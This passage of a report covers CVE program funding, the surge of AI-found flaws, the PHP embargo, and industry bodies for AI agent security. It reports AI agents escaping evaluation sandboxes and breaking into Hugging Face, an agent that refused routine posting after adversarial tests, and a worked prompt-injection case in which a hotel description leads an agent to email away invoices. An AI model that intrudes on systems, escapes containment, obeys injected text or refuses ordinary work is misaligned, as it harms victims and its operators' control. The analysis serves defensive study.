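A lasting legal basis would remove some of the danger. In June 2026 two House members proposed one as an amendment to the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*; runZero). It would place the program under CISA by law, let its money carry over from year to year and allow foreign governments to contribute. It would also replace the 24-seat board with one of at most 15 members. CISA's director would appoint all the rotating members and could remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty. CISA wanted a firmer legal footing but warned that rigid rules could stop the program from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). On June 30 the House rejected the rule for debating the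 bill, so members did not vote on the amendment then.

Beardsley liked much of the proposal but feared that overt American control would drive other countries to build their own lists. But Beardsley also noted that foreign scientists readily work with NASA and the US weather service. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a weather forecast doesn't reveal which of a country's computers are open to attack.

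The CVE Foundation would spread both the cost and the control of the list. Allor wanted governments to contribute money without getting a veto, but admitted that they tend to expect one. In late 2025 Allor also said that one financial backer was waiting for another to come forward publicly, and expected several to do so within weeks. Olson's theory predicts this kind of hesitation. By March 2026 the government's money seemed secure and the Foundation was reconsidering its plans, with Allor questioning the need for a fight.

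The difficulty in funding the CVE program is deciding how to divide the cost. If the program costs $25 million a year and adds 45,000 records, each record costs about $560. Charging vendors per record would be simple, but it would be a mistake because they could save money by not disclosing vulnerabilities. Equal dues would come to about $53,000 for each of the 470 numbering authorities, which is trivial for Microsoft but unaffordable for a volunteer project like curl. The large vendors would therefore end up paying most of the cost, and OpenSSF's experience suggests that they would expect most of the seats.

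In October 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposed a compromise, the Global Vulnerability Catalog. It would build on CVE and keep the US government in a governing role, but take funding from other governments, industry and charities. Nicholas Leiserson, a co-author of the proposal, argued that a catalog loses almost all its value once it splits into competing versions, and that governments with no say in how it is run are the most likely to start their own.

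In a 2022 law, the European Union ordered its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to build a vulnerability database, which opened in May 2025, weeks after the funding scare in Washington. Luxembourg's incident response center, CIRCL, launched a decentralized scheme called GCVE in the same week that the CVE Foundation launched, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. Each GCVE participant gets its own number and issues identifiers as it likes, without requesting blocks of them. An existing entry such as CVE-2025-1234 becomes GCVE-0-2025-1234, much as in Seifried's scheme nine years earlier.

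Several linked lists would protect users from the failure of any one of them, but they could duplicate entries. If CERT/CC and CIRCL each name the flaw in the picture code separately, the hospital's scanner may report two problems, or miss one, until somebody notices that both names refer to the same flaw. With three lists there are only three pairs to match, so the work is manageable as long as each list includes the others' identifiers. Mann and Christey found in 1999 that nobody was maintaining such links. The European database includes CVE numbers, but a government that wanted its companies to report only to the national list would have less reason to maintain the links.

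So far the alternatives have moved closer to CVE. ENISA became a Root in November 2025, which lets it recruit and supervise numbering authorities in Europe, and CIRCL (2026) joined as a numbering authority under it the following May. Some Europeans remain uneasy about sending technical data to a system funded by the US government, and CSO Online reported early discussions about replacing the CVE identifier with an ENISA one in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. That change would split the list more than any of the new databases has, because companies would be legally required to use the European identifier. For now, ENISA has its own database and trained staff, and European vendors still use CVE names. If another US contract lapsed, Europe could probably keep naming flaws under the existing rules while someone found new funding.

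## Handling flaws that AI finds in bulk, 2026

Soon after the CVE program's funding became secure, the number of flaws that needed identifiers started to double. Finding a serious flaw used to take an expert days or weeks, which limited the number of reports. In 2026 AI models removed much of that limit. People still had to spend time checking reports, writing safe patches and getting users to install them, and most of the year's new arrangements tried to pool or ration that time.

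### More flaws and more attacks

| CVE records | Who counted or forecast them | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | CVE.ICU, a site that counts records | 48,150 |
| All of 2026, forecast | FIRST | 66,000 |
| 2026 to September 18 | CISA | More than 67,000 |
| All of 2026, as projected in September | CVEForecast.org | 96,000 |
| 2026 to the afternoon of November 13 | VulnCheck | 100,222 |
| 2026 to the morning of November 14 | CVE.ICU | 97,664 |

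DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* reports FIRST's forecast, which would have meant a 37 percent rise over 2025. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the September figures. The CVE list passed that month's projection with more than six weeks of the year left. About 260 records appeared each day until mid-September, and more than 500 appeared each day over the next eight weeks.

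The two November counts come from *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen 2026). The later count is smaller, so they must use different counting rules. They may differ on withdrawn records, or on flaws that got a 2025 number but became public in 2026. The gap is under 3 percent, and by either count the list more than doubled in a year. Earlier changes in what counts as one flaw, such as the Linux kernel developers' 2024 policy, came too soon to explain the jump.

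Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI searches for flaws. Little of that comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 entries by November 9, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. Glasswing's partners may have reported others under their own names, but most of the rise seems to come from many researchers and companies using whatever AI tools they can get.

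Attackers still use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at a steady 1.4 percent, or 1,363 flaws so far in 2026. Because the total has doubled, a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (Woollacott, 2026) similarly reports that Google found exploitation had grown by almost 100 percent and that AI was changing the types of flaw people discover. CISA's list of exploited flaws grew more slowly. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by November 27, against 224 in 2025, a rise of 45 percent. CISA wants reliable evidence of attacks before it lists a flaw, so its list is shorter and may understate the increase.

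Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. If VulnCheck grouped flaws by publication date, part of that drop may be an artifact, because the newer flaws have had less time to attract late attacks. The security company CrowdStrike found that when working attack code was public, 88 percent of attacks began within 48 hours of its release.

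### The queue behind discovery

By June 2026, fewer than 5 percent of the thousands of confirmed open-source flaws that had surfaced in the preceding months had patches, according to Varun Badhwar, who runs the security company Endor Labs (Linux Foundation, 2026). Endor Labs sells help with the problem, and some of the flaws were too new to have patches. But even if the true share were several times higher, most of the flaws would still be unpatched.

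PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, had a flaw that went unfixed long after it was found. In 2024 Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for an audit of PHP's code, and a developer repairing one of the auditors' findings noticed a deeper problem in what PHP does when it runs out of memory. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team drafted several repairs, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure". On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif showed that a stranger could use the flaw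 to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz did so less than two weeks later.

Public money had therefore paid for an early warning, but the project had too few people and too poor a way of making decisions to act on it. The team has since started moving toward majority decisions.

False and duplicate reports take up the time of the same few people who handle real ones. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) states that between July 1 and mid-October the PHP team published 15 CVE entries and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, could not be reproduced or described no vulnerability. Daubois, a member of the team, writes that ruling out a false crash report takes as long as confirming a real one. On that basis, roughly seven-eighths of the checking time went to reports that led to no entry, though some of them prompted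 useful repairs. The team uses AI models to test reports and group those with the same cause, and a person makes every decision.

PHP can at least assign CVE identifiers to its own flaws, because it became a numbering authority in 2019. Projects that get their identifiers through GitHub may wait weeks because its review queue has grown so long. Spreading the numbering among many organizations rescued CVE after 2016, and it still works for those that took on the role, but the rest now depend on a new bottleneck.

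Since October 26, the curl project has taken reports of low- and medium-severity flaws as public GitHub issues and kept its private channel for more severe ones. Over 90 percent of the reports it received in recent years fell below high severity and would now be public. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, hopes that more people will help assess and repair flaws in the open. Attackers can read the issues too, but secrecy protects users less when anyone with an AI tool can find the same minor flaws.

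JFrog, a software company, found that 54 of 55 CVE records from one source described invented flaws. Such records are easy to create because the CVE rules require little detail and favor assigning an identifier in doubtful cases. These rules protect finders from vendors who deny real flaws, and they did little harm when a plausible false report took some effort to write. A language model can now produce dozens in minutes. One bad source is weak evidence about the other 100,000 records, and 54 records would be about 0.05 percent of that total, but each false record can send an administrator looking for a flaw that doesn't exist.

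### Deciding what to install first

Users are as short of time as maintainers. A single update can now contain up to 1,000 fixes, and *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* (Wilson, 2026) argues that such totals are of little use to defenders because some bugs are much easier to exploit than others. In June, CISA ordered federal agencies to set patching deadlines by answering four questions instead of using a severity score. The picture code from the earlier examples shows how the same flaw can get two different answers.

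| CISA's question | A public website that opens uploaded pictures | A hospital's internal records system |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders reach the system from the internet? | Yes | No |
| Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws? | Yes | Yes |
| Can an attacker automate the whole attack? | Yes | No, a clerk has to open the file |
| How much control does the attacker gain? | Full | Full |

The website is an example of the worst case, in which an agency must install the fix within three days and check whether someone has already broken in. The hospital system can wait longer. The order puts into practice FIRST's advice to CVSS users. It binds only federal agencies, but any organization can copy it.

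### Akrites

The Linux Foundation launched Akrites on June 25, 2026, to give maintainers one partner instead of many separate reporters. Its 19 founding members, counting Microsoft and GitHub as one, included the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, and security firms such as Endor Labs and Chainguard. If several members found the missing check in the picture code, the process would run roughly as follows.

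1. Each finder sends its report to Akrites's shared response team, and the volunteer who maintains the code hears nothing yet.
2. The team confirms the flaw and merges the reports.
3. The maintainer receives one report with a tested fix, and decides whether to use it.
4. Akrites coordinates the publication date under a single disclosure process and helps operators of critical infrastructure install the patch.

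Akrites is built mostly from existing parts, including CVE identifiers, CVSS and EPSS scores, and FIRST's Traffic Light Protocol. The merging in its second step addresses the problem CVE's founders faced in 1998, except that duplicate descriptions of a flaw now arrive before it is public, when it has no common name to match them by.

The process reduces the maintainer's load only to the extent that finders use it. If ten groups find the same flaw and six of them go through Akrites, the maintainer gets five reports instead of ten. Mike Dolan, a senior Linux Foundation lawyer, has acknowledged that many finders may not take part, and that in this field "the track record is mixed". Chainguard, IBM and Red Hat back Akrites but also run their own repair schemes.

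Alpha-Omega supplied the initial funding, and the founding members promised engineers, expertise and funds, but the announcement gave no budget. Any company can use the published fixes for free, so members need another reason to pay. Access to the confidential process is an obvious one, and it resembles the early warnings that CERT/CC's sponsors bought around 2000. Akrites says it will help critical infrastructure patch before attackers strike, and several members are banks or telephone companies. If members learn about flaws first because they pay, outside researchers may object, as Next Generation Security Software did in 2003. Akrites would address that objection if it chose early recipients by public need and published that rule.

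Akrites also promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" when a critical package has no active maintainer. This provoked an argument on Openwall's oss-security mailing list. *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Perez, 2026) quotes a complaint by Eli Schwartz, who had heard that members could pay their dues in AI model credits and that Akrites would take over any project that fixed its flaws too slowly. Schwartz thought the companies should have offered exhausted maintainers the financial support they had lacked for 20 years. Instead, in Schwartz's view, the companies would copy a project and "fix it without you". Perez, a Debian developer, asked where Akrites had said this.

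Wheeler (2026), replying in the same thread, pointed out that the last-resort role applies only where there is no active maintainer, and that otherwise fixes go to the original project on the maintainers' terms. Wheeler works at the Linux Foundation but does not speak for Akrites. The correction is right about the announcement and refutes the claim about slow projects, but it does not settle who decides that a maintainer has become inactive. A hasty decision in 2022 would have taken xz away from its tired volunteer maintainer, who needed help instead. Akrites needs a public test for inactivity, with a notice period and a way for a returning maintainer to take the project back.

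Wheeler's message also did not address the complaint about money. Rebecca Rumbul, who heads the Rust Foundation, said in the launch announcement that Akrites promised maintainers financial and full-time support. If most contributions turn out to be AI credits, they will pay for more scanning, which maintainers already have too much of.

### Gold Eagle

In July 2026, the US government opened Gold Eagle, its own clearinghouse for flaws found by AI. Executive Order 14409 created it, and the Treasury Department hosts it, with CISA and the Pentagon as partners. Participation is voluntary. The order cannot protect companies from lawsuits over what they share, so Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 sharing law for that protection. In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official said that without the law's renewal "this effort is fundamentally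 challenged". Congress has since extended the law only for short periods.

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, helped build the platform that receives reports. Gold Eagle checks that each flaw is real, removes duplicates, and tries to stop participants from scanning the same code twice. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws matter most and work on repairs. Disclosure to vendors goes through VINCE, the shared case platform that CERT/CC opened in 2020. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley, notes that Gold Eagle supplements the existing channels, so someone who finds a flaw in the traditional way should still report it directly through VINCE. The firm advises companies to check whether the 2015 law covers what they plan to share and, if it may not, to look for protection in the contract terms.

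Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before". Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first. That more modest aim is close to the "ruthless prioritization" that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for in August. The agencies do not appear to have published any count of reports checked, duplicates removed or patches delivered, so neither side yet has results to support its view.

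Earlier experience partly supports the doubters. Automated Indicator Sharing, another voluntary federal program, received few contributions, and its data was poor. Gold Eagle avoids some of these problems because it checks reports before passing them on, and a vendor can act on a confirmed flaw in its own product. But it needs AI companies to keep sending what they find. It also gathers many unpatched flaws in one place, and when it opened, officials were still building a system to distribute them without leaks. Some finders, especially abroad, may hesitate to give unpatched flaws to a program that the Pentagon helps run, because militaries also use such flaws in attacks.

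### Better records and a different NVD

Both bodies depend on CVE records that other organizations write. In September, CISA addressed the quality of those records with a framework that covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. Experts quoted in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) see the growing volume as the main reason for the framework.

CISA's proposed measures include how quickly the program makes decisions, how it finds and resolves conflicts of interest, how many numbering authorities are active, what share of records meet set criteria, and how often records need correction after publication. A count of conflicts of interest would be useful because none has been available. The correction rate is a weaker measure because an invented record that no one challenges is never corrected, so it would count as good. Trying to reproduce the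 flaws in a random sample of records would catch both careless and invented ones, but it would take time from the same experts who already have too little.

These measures are only possibilities, and CISA set no targets or deadlines. *Change on Horizon for CVE Program* (gHale, 2026) connects the four areas to the six lines of work in CISA's already published CVE strategy, so for now the framework mostly reorganizes existing plans. The framework would change more if CISA published the results for each numbering authority, because customers could then see which vendors keep poor records.

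NIST asked the public in August how to modernize NVD. About 125 new flaws were arriving each day when NVD fell badly behind in early 2024, and more than 500 were in the fall of 2026. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a reply by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek for the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute, argues that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing flaws. It proposes four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem, a much larger task than repairing one database. NIST could not do this alone, because CISA and MITRE control the records that NVD builds on. CISA agrees in part, writing in its framework that better technology cannot replace better governance and shared expectations about data.

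### The PHP embargo

After the August reports, the PHP project had to fix a flaw in a language that most websites use and give enough companies advance notice to have updates ready. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, said close to 100 vendors were working to the embargo. The planned release date was October 22.

When a request used up its memory allowance at the wrong moment, PHP abandoned the job and left half-built data behind, then later treated that data as complete. An attacker could choose the moment. The repair changed 390 files because much code had relied on the old behavior. The embargo also covered a second, related flaw. The order of events comes mainly from *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026), *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), and *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026).

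| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 11 | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw |
| September 25 | Developers open a proposed fix |
| October 17 | Security researchers see the first attempts to attack it |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers start circulating online |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake, then deletes it |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard releases corrected versions of PHP |
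| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches, a day ahead of plan |

The embargo lasted 70 days. By the calculation used for Heartbleed, a secret shared by 100 parties is more likely than not to get out, even if each is careful, so the leak was unsurprising. The project had prepared for one. In its advance notice, quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026), it reserved the right to release early if details became public or attacks began. It moved the release forward by only one day because the distributors who supply PHP to most users were still packaging the fix.

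Chainguard, a founding member of Akrites, did not wait. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said this was because much was already public, several vendors had reported attacks, and Chainguard had found the flaw itself on October 16 by giving an AI model a simple prompt. The company released its versions to everyone, including non-customers. Adermann replied that the vendors had seen only failed attempts and that nobody had consulted the PHP team. Lorenc said he had notified the group at once.

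*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, before any public leak. That supports Lorenc's fear that attackers already had a lead, though the attempts may have failed, and the PHP team knew of no working attack when it released the patches. Lorenc's point about the simple prompt is weaker than it looks, because one of the original researchers had already told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Releasing early gained Chainguard's users about six hours, but it also gave attackers a corrected version to compare with the old one while most other users had no update. If each vendor may act on its own reading of the evidence, an embargo ends as soon as one vendor loses confidence in it. The group would have done better to agree beforehand on what evidence ends an embargo and who decides.

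The leak also misled people who tried to protect themselves. Rumors gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0, but PHP had scored it 9.2. The most common advice was to switch off a setting that affected only the second flaw. For the main flaw, the project's first recommendation was to remove PHP's memory limit, so that an attacker could no longer predict when memory would run out. Daubois did not find this advice in any of the write-ups. Supporters of full disclosure had argued that a warned administrator can at least take precautions, but these administrators lacked the details that would have made the warning useful, and secrecy no longer protected them.

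*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded on October 30 that the industry had largely averted a wave of mass break-ins. By then, CISA and outside researchers had confirmed some successful attacks (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others had temporarily limited access to their sites, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the industry had overreacted. Quick patching probably prevented some attacks. The flaw was also harder to exploit than the headlines suggested, because researchers had shown an attack that worked on default settings for only one of the common ways of running PHP.

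Several groups found the same flaw with AI tools, which matters more for future embargoes than the leak does. If attackers have a 5 percent chance each week of finding a given flaw on their own, their chance is about 10 percent over a two-week embargo and about 40 percent over PHP's ten weeks. Long embargoes therefore become more dangerous as flaws get easier to find, but a repair that touches 390 files cannot be done quickly. Giving projects enough people to finish sooner would reduce both this risk and the risk of a leak, and the PHP Foundation has asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay for that.

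Someone made another serious PHP flaw public on October 23, two days after the patches were released, and the fix was not due until November 19 (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That left users exposed to a publicly known flaw for almost four weeks. The November release repaired seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix had been incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). The leak had shortened the developers' schedule by only a day, so haste at the end explains little of this. They had changed code that almost every request passes through, and a second attempt was always likely.

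## Industry bodies for AI agent security, 2024 to 2026

PHP's developers could repair the code that had caused their flaw, but after a prompt injection there may be no faulty code to repair. The model's developer, the tool's maker and the company that connected them can each blame the others. Between July 2024 and July 2026, companies and industry associations founded four bodies to work on agent security, and the US government started a program of its own. Much of their work concerns what happens when an agent uses a tool.

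### One request through MCP

A traveler asks an agent to find a hotel near Tuesday's meeting, book it and email the confirmation to a colleague. The agent is an app that contains an AI model. It connects through MCP to three servers, which are programs that offer tools to the model. One server reads the traveler's calendar, one finds and books hotels, and one reads and sends email. A different company may run each server.

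1. Each server sends the app a list of its tools, with a description of each in ordinary language. The app passes the lists to the model.
2. The traveler logs in to the three services. Each gives the app a token, a digital pass that sets out what the app may do on the traveler's behalf.
3. The model writes out the first call it wants to make, a calendar search for Tuesday. The app sends the call to the calendar server with the token attached.
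4. The server checks the token, runs the search and returns the address of the meeting as text.
5. The model calls the hotel server, which returns nearby hotels along with the descriptions that the hotels wrote of themselves.
6. The model chooses a hotel. The app asks the traveler to approve the payment, and the hotel server makes the booking.
7. The model calls the email server to send the confirmation.

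Suppose one hotel's description contains the hidden instruction from the earlier example to forward the traveler's invoices. If the model obeys, it makes two more calls to the email server, one to find the invoices and one to send them. Both calls are valid and come from the traveler's own app, so the email server has no basis for refusing them.

| Question | Where it comes up | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
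| Identity: who is calling? | Steps 2 to 4 | The server, by examining the token |
| Permission: may the caller do this? | Steps 2, 4 and 6 | The service that issued the token, and the traveler if the app asks |
| Untrusted text: who wrote what the model is reading? | Steps 1, 4 and 5 | Nobody reliably, because the model reads commands and data as one stream |

Step 1 is on the list because the model reads the tool descriptions, so a dishonest server can plant an instruction there before the traveler asks for anything. Tokens give only partial protection. The email token allows both reading and sending mail, so it permits the theft as well as the confirmation. A token that allowed only sending would have protected the invoices, but the agent could not have looked up an old booking.

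The November 2025 version of the MCP specification requires servers that use tokens to reject any meant for a different server. But it makes authorization optional, and it only recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call. According to the specification, the protocol can't enforce its own security principles, which leaves enforcement to the developers of apps and servers.

### Five bodies in two years

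| Body | Start | Host | Who pays | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) | July 2024 | OASIS, a nonprofit standards organization | Corporate sponsors | Papers |
| Agentic AI Foundation | December 2025 | Linux Foundation | Member companies | The MCP specification and other agent software |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | NIST, the US standards institute | US government | Consultations and research meant to lead to standards |
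| CSAI Foundation | March 2026 | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association | Members and at least one private donor | Specifications, certificates and CVE identifiers |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | July 2026 | NVIDIA, then the Linux Foundation | Members, largely through donated code | Tools and a draft system for reporting incidents |

CoSAI began with more than a dozen companies, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the founders. Sponsors sit on a governing board, and a technical steering committee oversees four workstreams. CoSAI's best-known product is a paper on MCP. According to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), the paper sorts nearly 40 threats into 12 categories and separates familiar security problems that AI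 makes worse from problems that arise only when a language model uses tools. In the hotel example, a server that fails to check tokens belongs to the first group and the hidden line to the second. The distinction is useful because a company's security staff already know how to handle the first group.

The Agentic AI Foundation looks after MCP. Anthropic, which created the protocol, donated it in December 2025, while the payments company Block contributed an agent program and OpenAI contributed a format for giving instructions to coding agents. The eight founding top-tier members were Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The governing board controls the budget and decides which new projects to accept, but each project makes its own technical decisions, so MCP's existing maintainers still decide what goes into the specification.

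NIST's initiative, from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, aims to encourage industry-led standards for agents, support open protocols, and fund research on agents' security and identity. NIST began by asking the public how to secure agents and how an agent should prove its identity and what it is allowed to do. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, though federal agencies and their suppliers often have to follow them.

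The Cloud Security Alliance had more than 500 corporate members when it set up the CSAI Foundation as its charitable arm. *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (Reavis, 2026) describes six programs, including two open specifications for controlling what agents may do, professional certificates, and a scanner that rates AI models and MCP servers and publishes leaderboards. The foundation has also become a CVE numbering authority for AI-specific flaws. Security executives help choose its research through monthly briefings and private meetings.

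Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, also reports a problem with certifying agents. After repeated tests with hostile requests, one of the foundation's agents refused to post to a community website, which it had done routinely for weeks. The agent attributed the refusal to the tests, but this was a single agent, and a model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause. The case still points to a real difficulty, since an agent that refuses everything would pass any test that counts only harmful actions.

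NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, and by August 4 it had more than 120 members. The alliance wants defenders to have AI models, tools and controls that they can inspect and run on their own computers. It builds on OpenSSF and the Akrites repair scheme. The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on September 2, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), and the Linux Foundation (2026) formally announced the move on September 14.

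### What people can use, and whether they do

| Kind of output | Examples | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | CoSAI's papers | Little beyond interest from other bodies |
| Specifications | MCP; the CSAI Foundation's two specifications for agents | Very strong for MCP as a protocol, weak for its optional security features |
| Working code | Tools from NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon and others | Good in a few cases, but often from before the alliance existed |
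| Certificates and identifiers | The CSAI Foundation's programs | Too new to judge |

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) lists six publications between September 2025 and May 2026, on subjects such as signing AI models, responding to incidents, and dividing responsibility between the suppliers and users of AI systems. A second version of the MCP guidance is on the way. This is respectable output for a volunteer effort, but nobody has to follow any of it. The number of servers changed because of the January paper would be better evidence of the work's value than the number of papers.

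MCP is the one clear success in adoption. When Anthropic handed MCP over, the company counted more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the kits developers use to build them. Automated systems account for many of those downloads, but Anthropic's main competitors had also adopted the protocol. Like the CVE list, MCP took little effort to support, and each new participant made it more useful to the others.

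Security practice lagged behind. In 2025 the security company Astrix examined about 5,200 open-source MCP servers and found that 88 percent needed credentials, but 53 percent relied on long-lived fixed keys, which a thief can use until someone cancels them. Only 8.5 percent used OAuth, the login system on which the specification bases its tokens. Astrix sells protection for such credentials, but its figures are still a useful baseline because they predate the Agentic AI Foundation. If the foundation and CoSAI are having an effect, a repeat of the count should show a much higher share of servers using OAuth.

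Most of the alliance's code came from its members' existing work. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists Microsoft's PyRIT, which automates attacks on AI systems to find weaknesses, and Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what. Both companies had released these tools years earlier. The best figure on use comes from Uber, whose monitoring system reconstructs what an agent did, from the first prompt to the outcome, and covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 of the company's devices. This shows that the method works at scale inside one large company, but not that anyone else has installed the key parts of the code that Uber has published.

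### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The alliance's most ambitious proposal followed an attack on one of its members. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download, announced that an intruder had entered part of its internal systems earlier that week. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole attack. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

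On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. They ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, and had acted in ways nobody anticipated during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI's models had broken into several organizations, and that Anthropic's models had also escaped test environments and hacked other companies.

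Hugging Face also needed AI to respond to the attack, because it had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyze. Commercial AI tools blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so its staff ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

The public learned the full story because the victim chose to publish and the company responsible then came forward. Arnold and Llerena argue for better requirements to share such information. The White House was working on a plan to oversee the most powerful models, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the version officials showed companies in early August contained no process for reporting incidents publicly.

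### The SAFE proposal

The alliance proposed to fill part of the gap itself. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that on August 4, one week after forming, the alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat. They include the victim of the July intrusion but not OpenAI.

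Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Members would report any case in which an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. Under the draft, an operator must report what its agent did even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

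If a member had recognized an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face on Tuesday, July 21, these deadlines would apply.

| Deadline | Date | What the member must do |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | From July 21 | Tell the affected organizations |
| 72 hours | July 24 | Tell customers whose data had credibly been exposed |
| 4 business days | July 27 | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
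| 30 days | August 20 | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | October 19 | Give an update on repairs |

The travel agent that forwarded the invoices would also fall under the rules, because it exposed confidential information. The company running it would have to keep the prompts, the tool calls, and a record of the identities and permissions involved. Investigators could then see that the instruction to forward the invoices came from a hotel's description and that the email token was broad enough to allow it.

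SAFE would keep individual reports confidential, look for recurring failures, and publish recommendations and tests that any company could use. After an incident in which an agent got into real systems, SAFE might recommend blocking all network connections by default, listing the targets an agent may touch, and stopping the agent automatically whenever its permitted scope is unclear. Government agencies could watch as "non-controlling observers". The 30-day public report is the weakest part of the scheme because publication is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", which would usually give a cautious lawyer grounds to withhold it.

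Members would also take a legal risk. The draft offers no safe harbor (protection from lawsuits or penalties over what a company reports). The 2015 sharing law protects firms that share data about attacks, but it is less clear that it covers a company's account of how its own agent attacked somebody. NVIDIA's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. He was describing reactions to a voluntary draft, before any company had to share an embarrassing record.

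SAFE's designers modeled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the comparison makes SAFE's missing legal protection look more serious. Pilots send NASA confidential accounts of their mistakes, NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA also compared the harness, the software around a model that runs its tool calls, to an aircraft's flight recorder. But flight recorders matter most after accidents, when a separate government agency investigates with legal power to take the evidence. SAFE would ask for similar evidence without that power and without NASA's protection for people who report.

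In early September the Open Secure AI Alliance's page *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and the alliance does not appear to have announced a final version since. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in mid-September that OpenAI had published its own reporting framework and disclosed six more incidents. That is more disclosure than SAFE has yet produced. But a company that writes its own framework also decides what counts as an incident, and outsiders can't compare its record with a competitor's unless both use the same definitions.

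### Overlap and the MOSAIC forum

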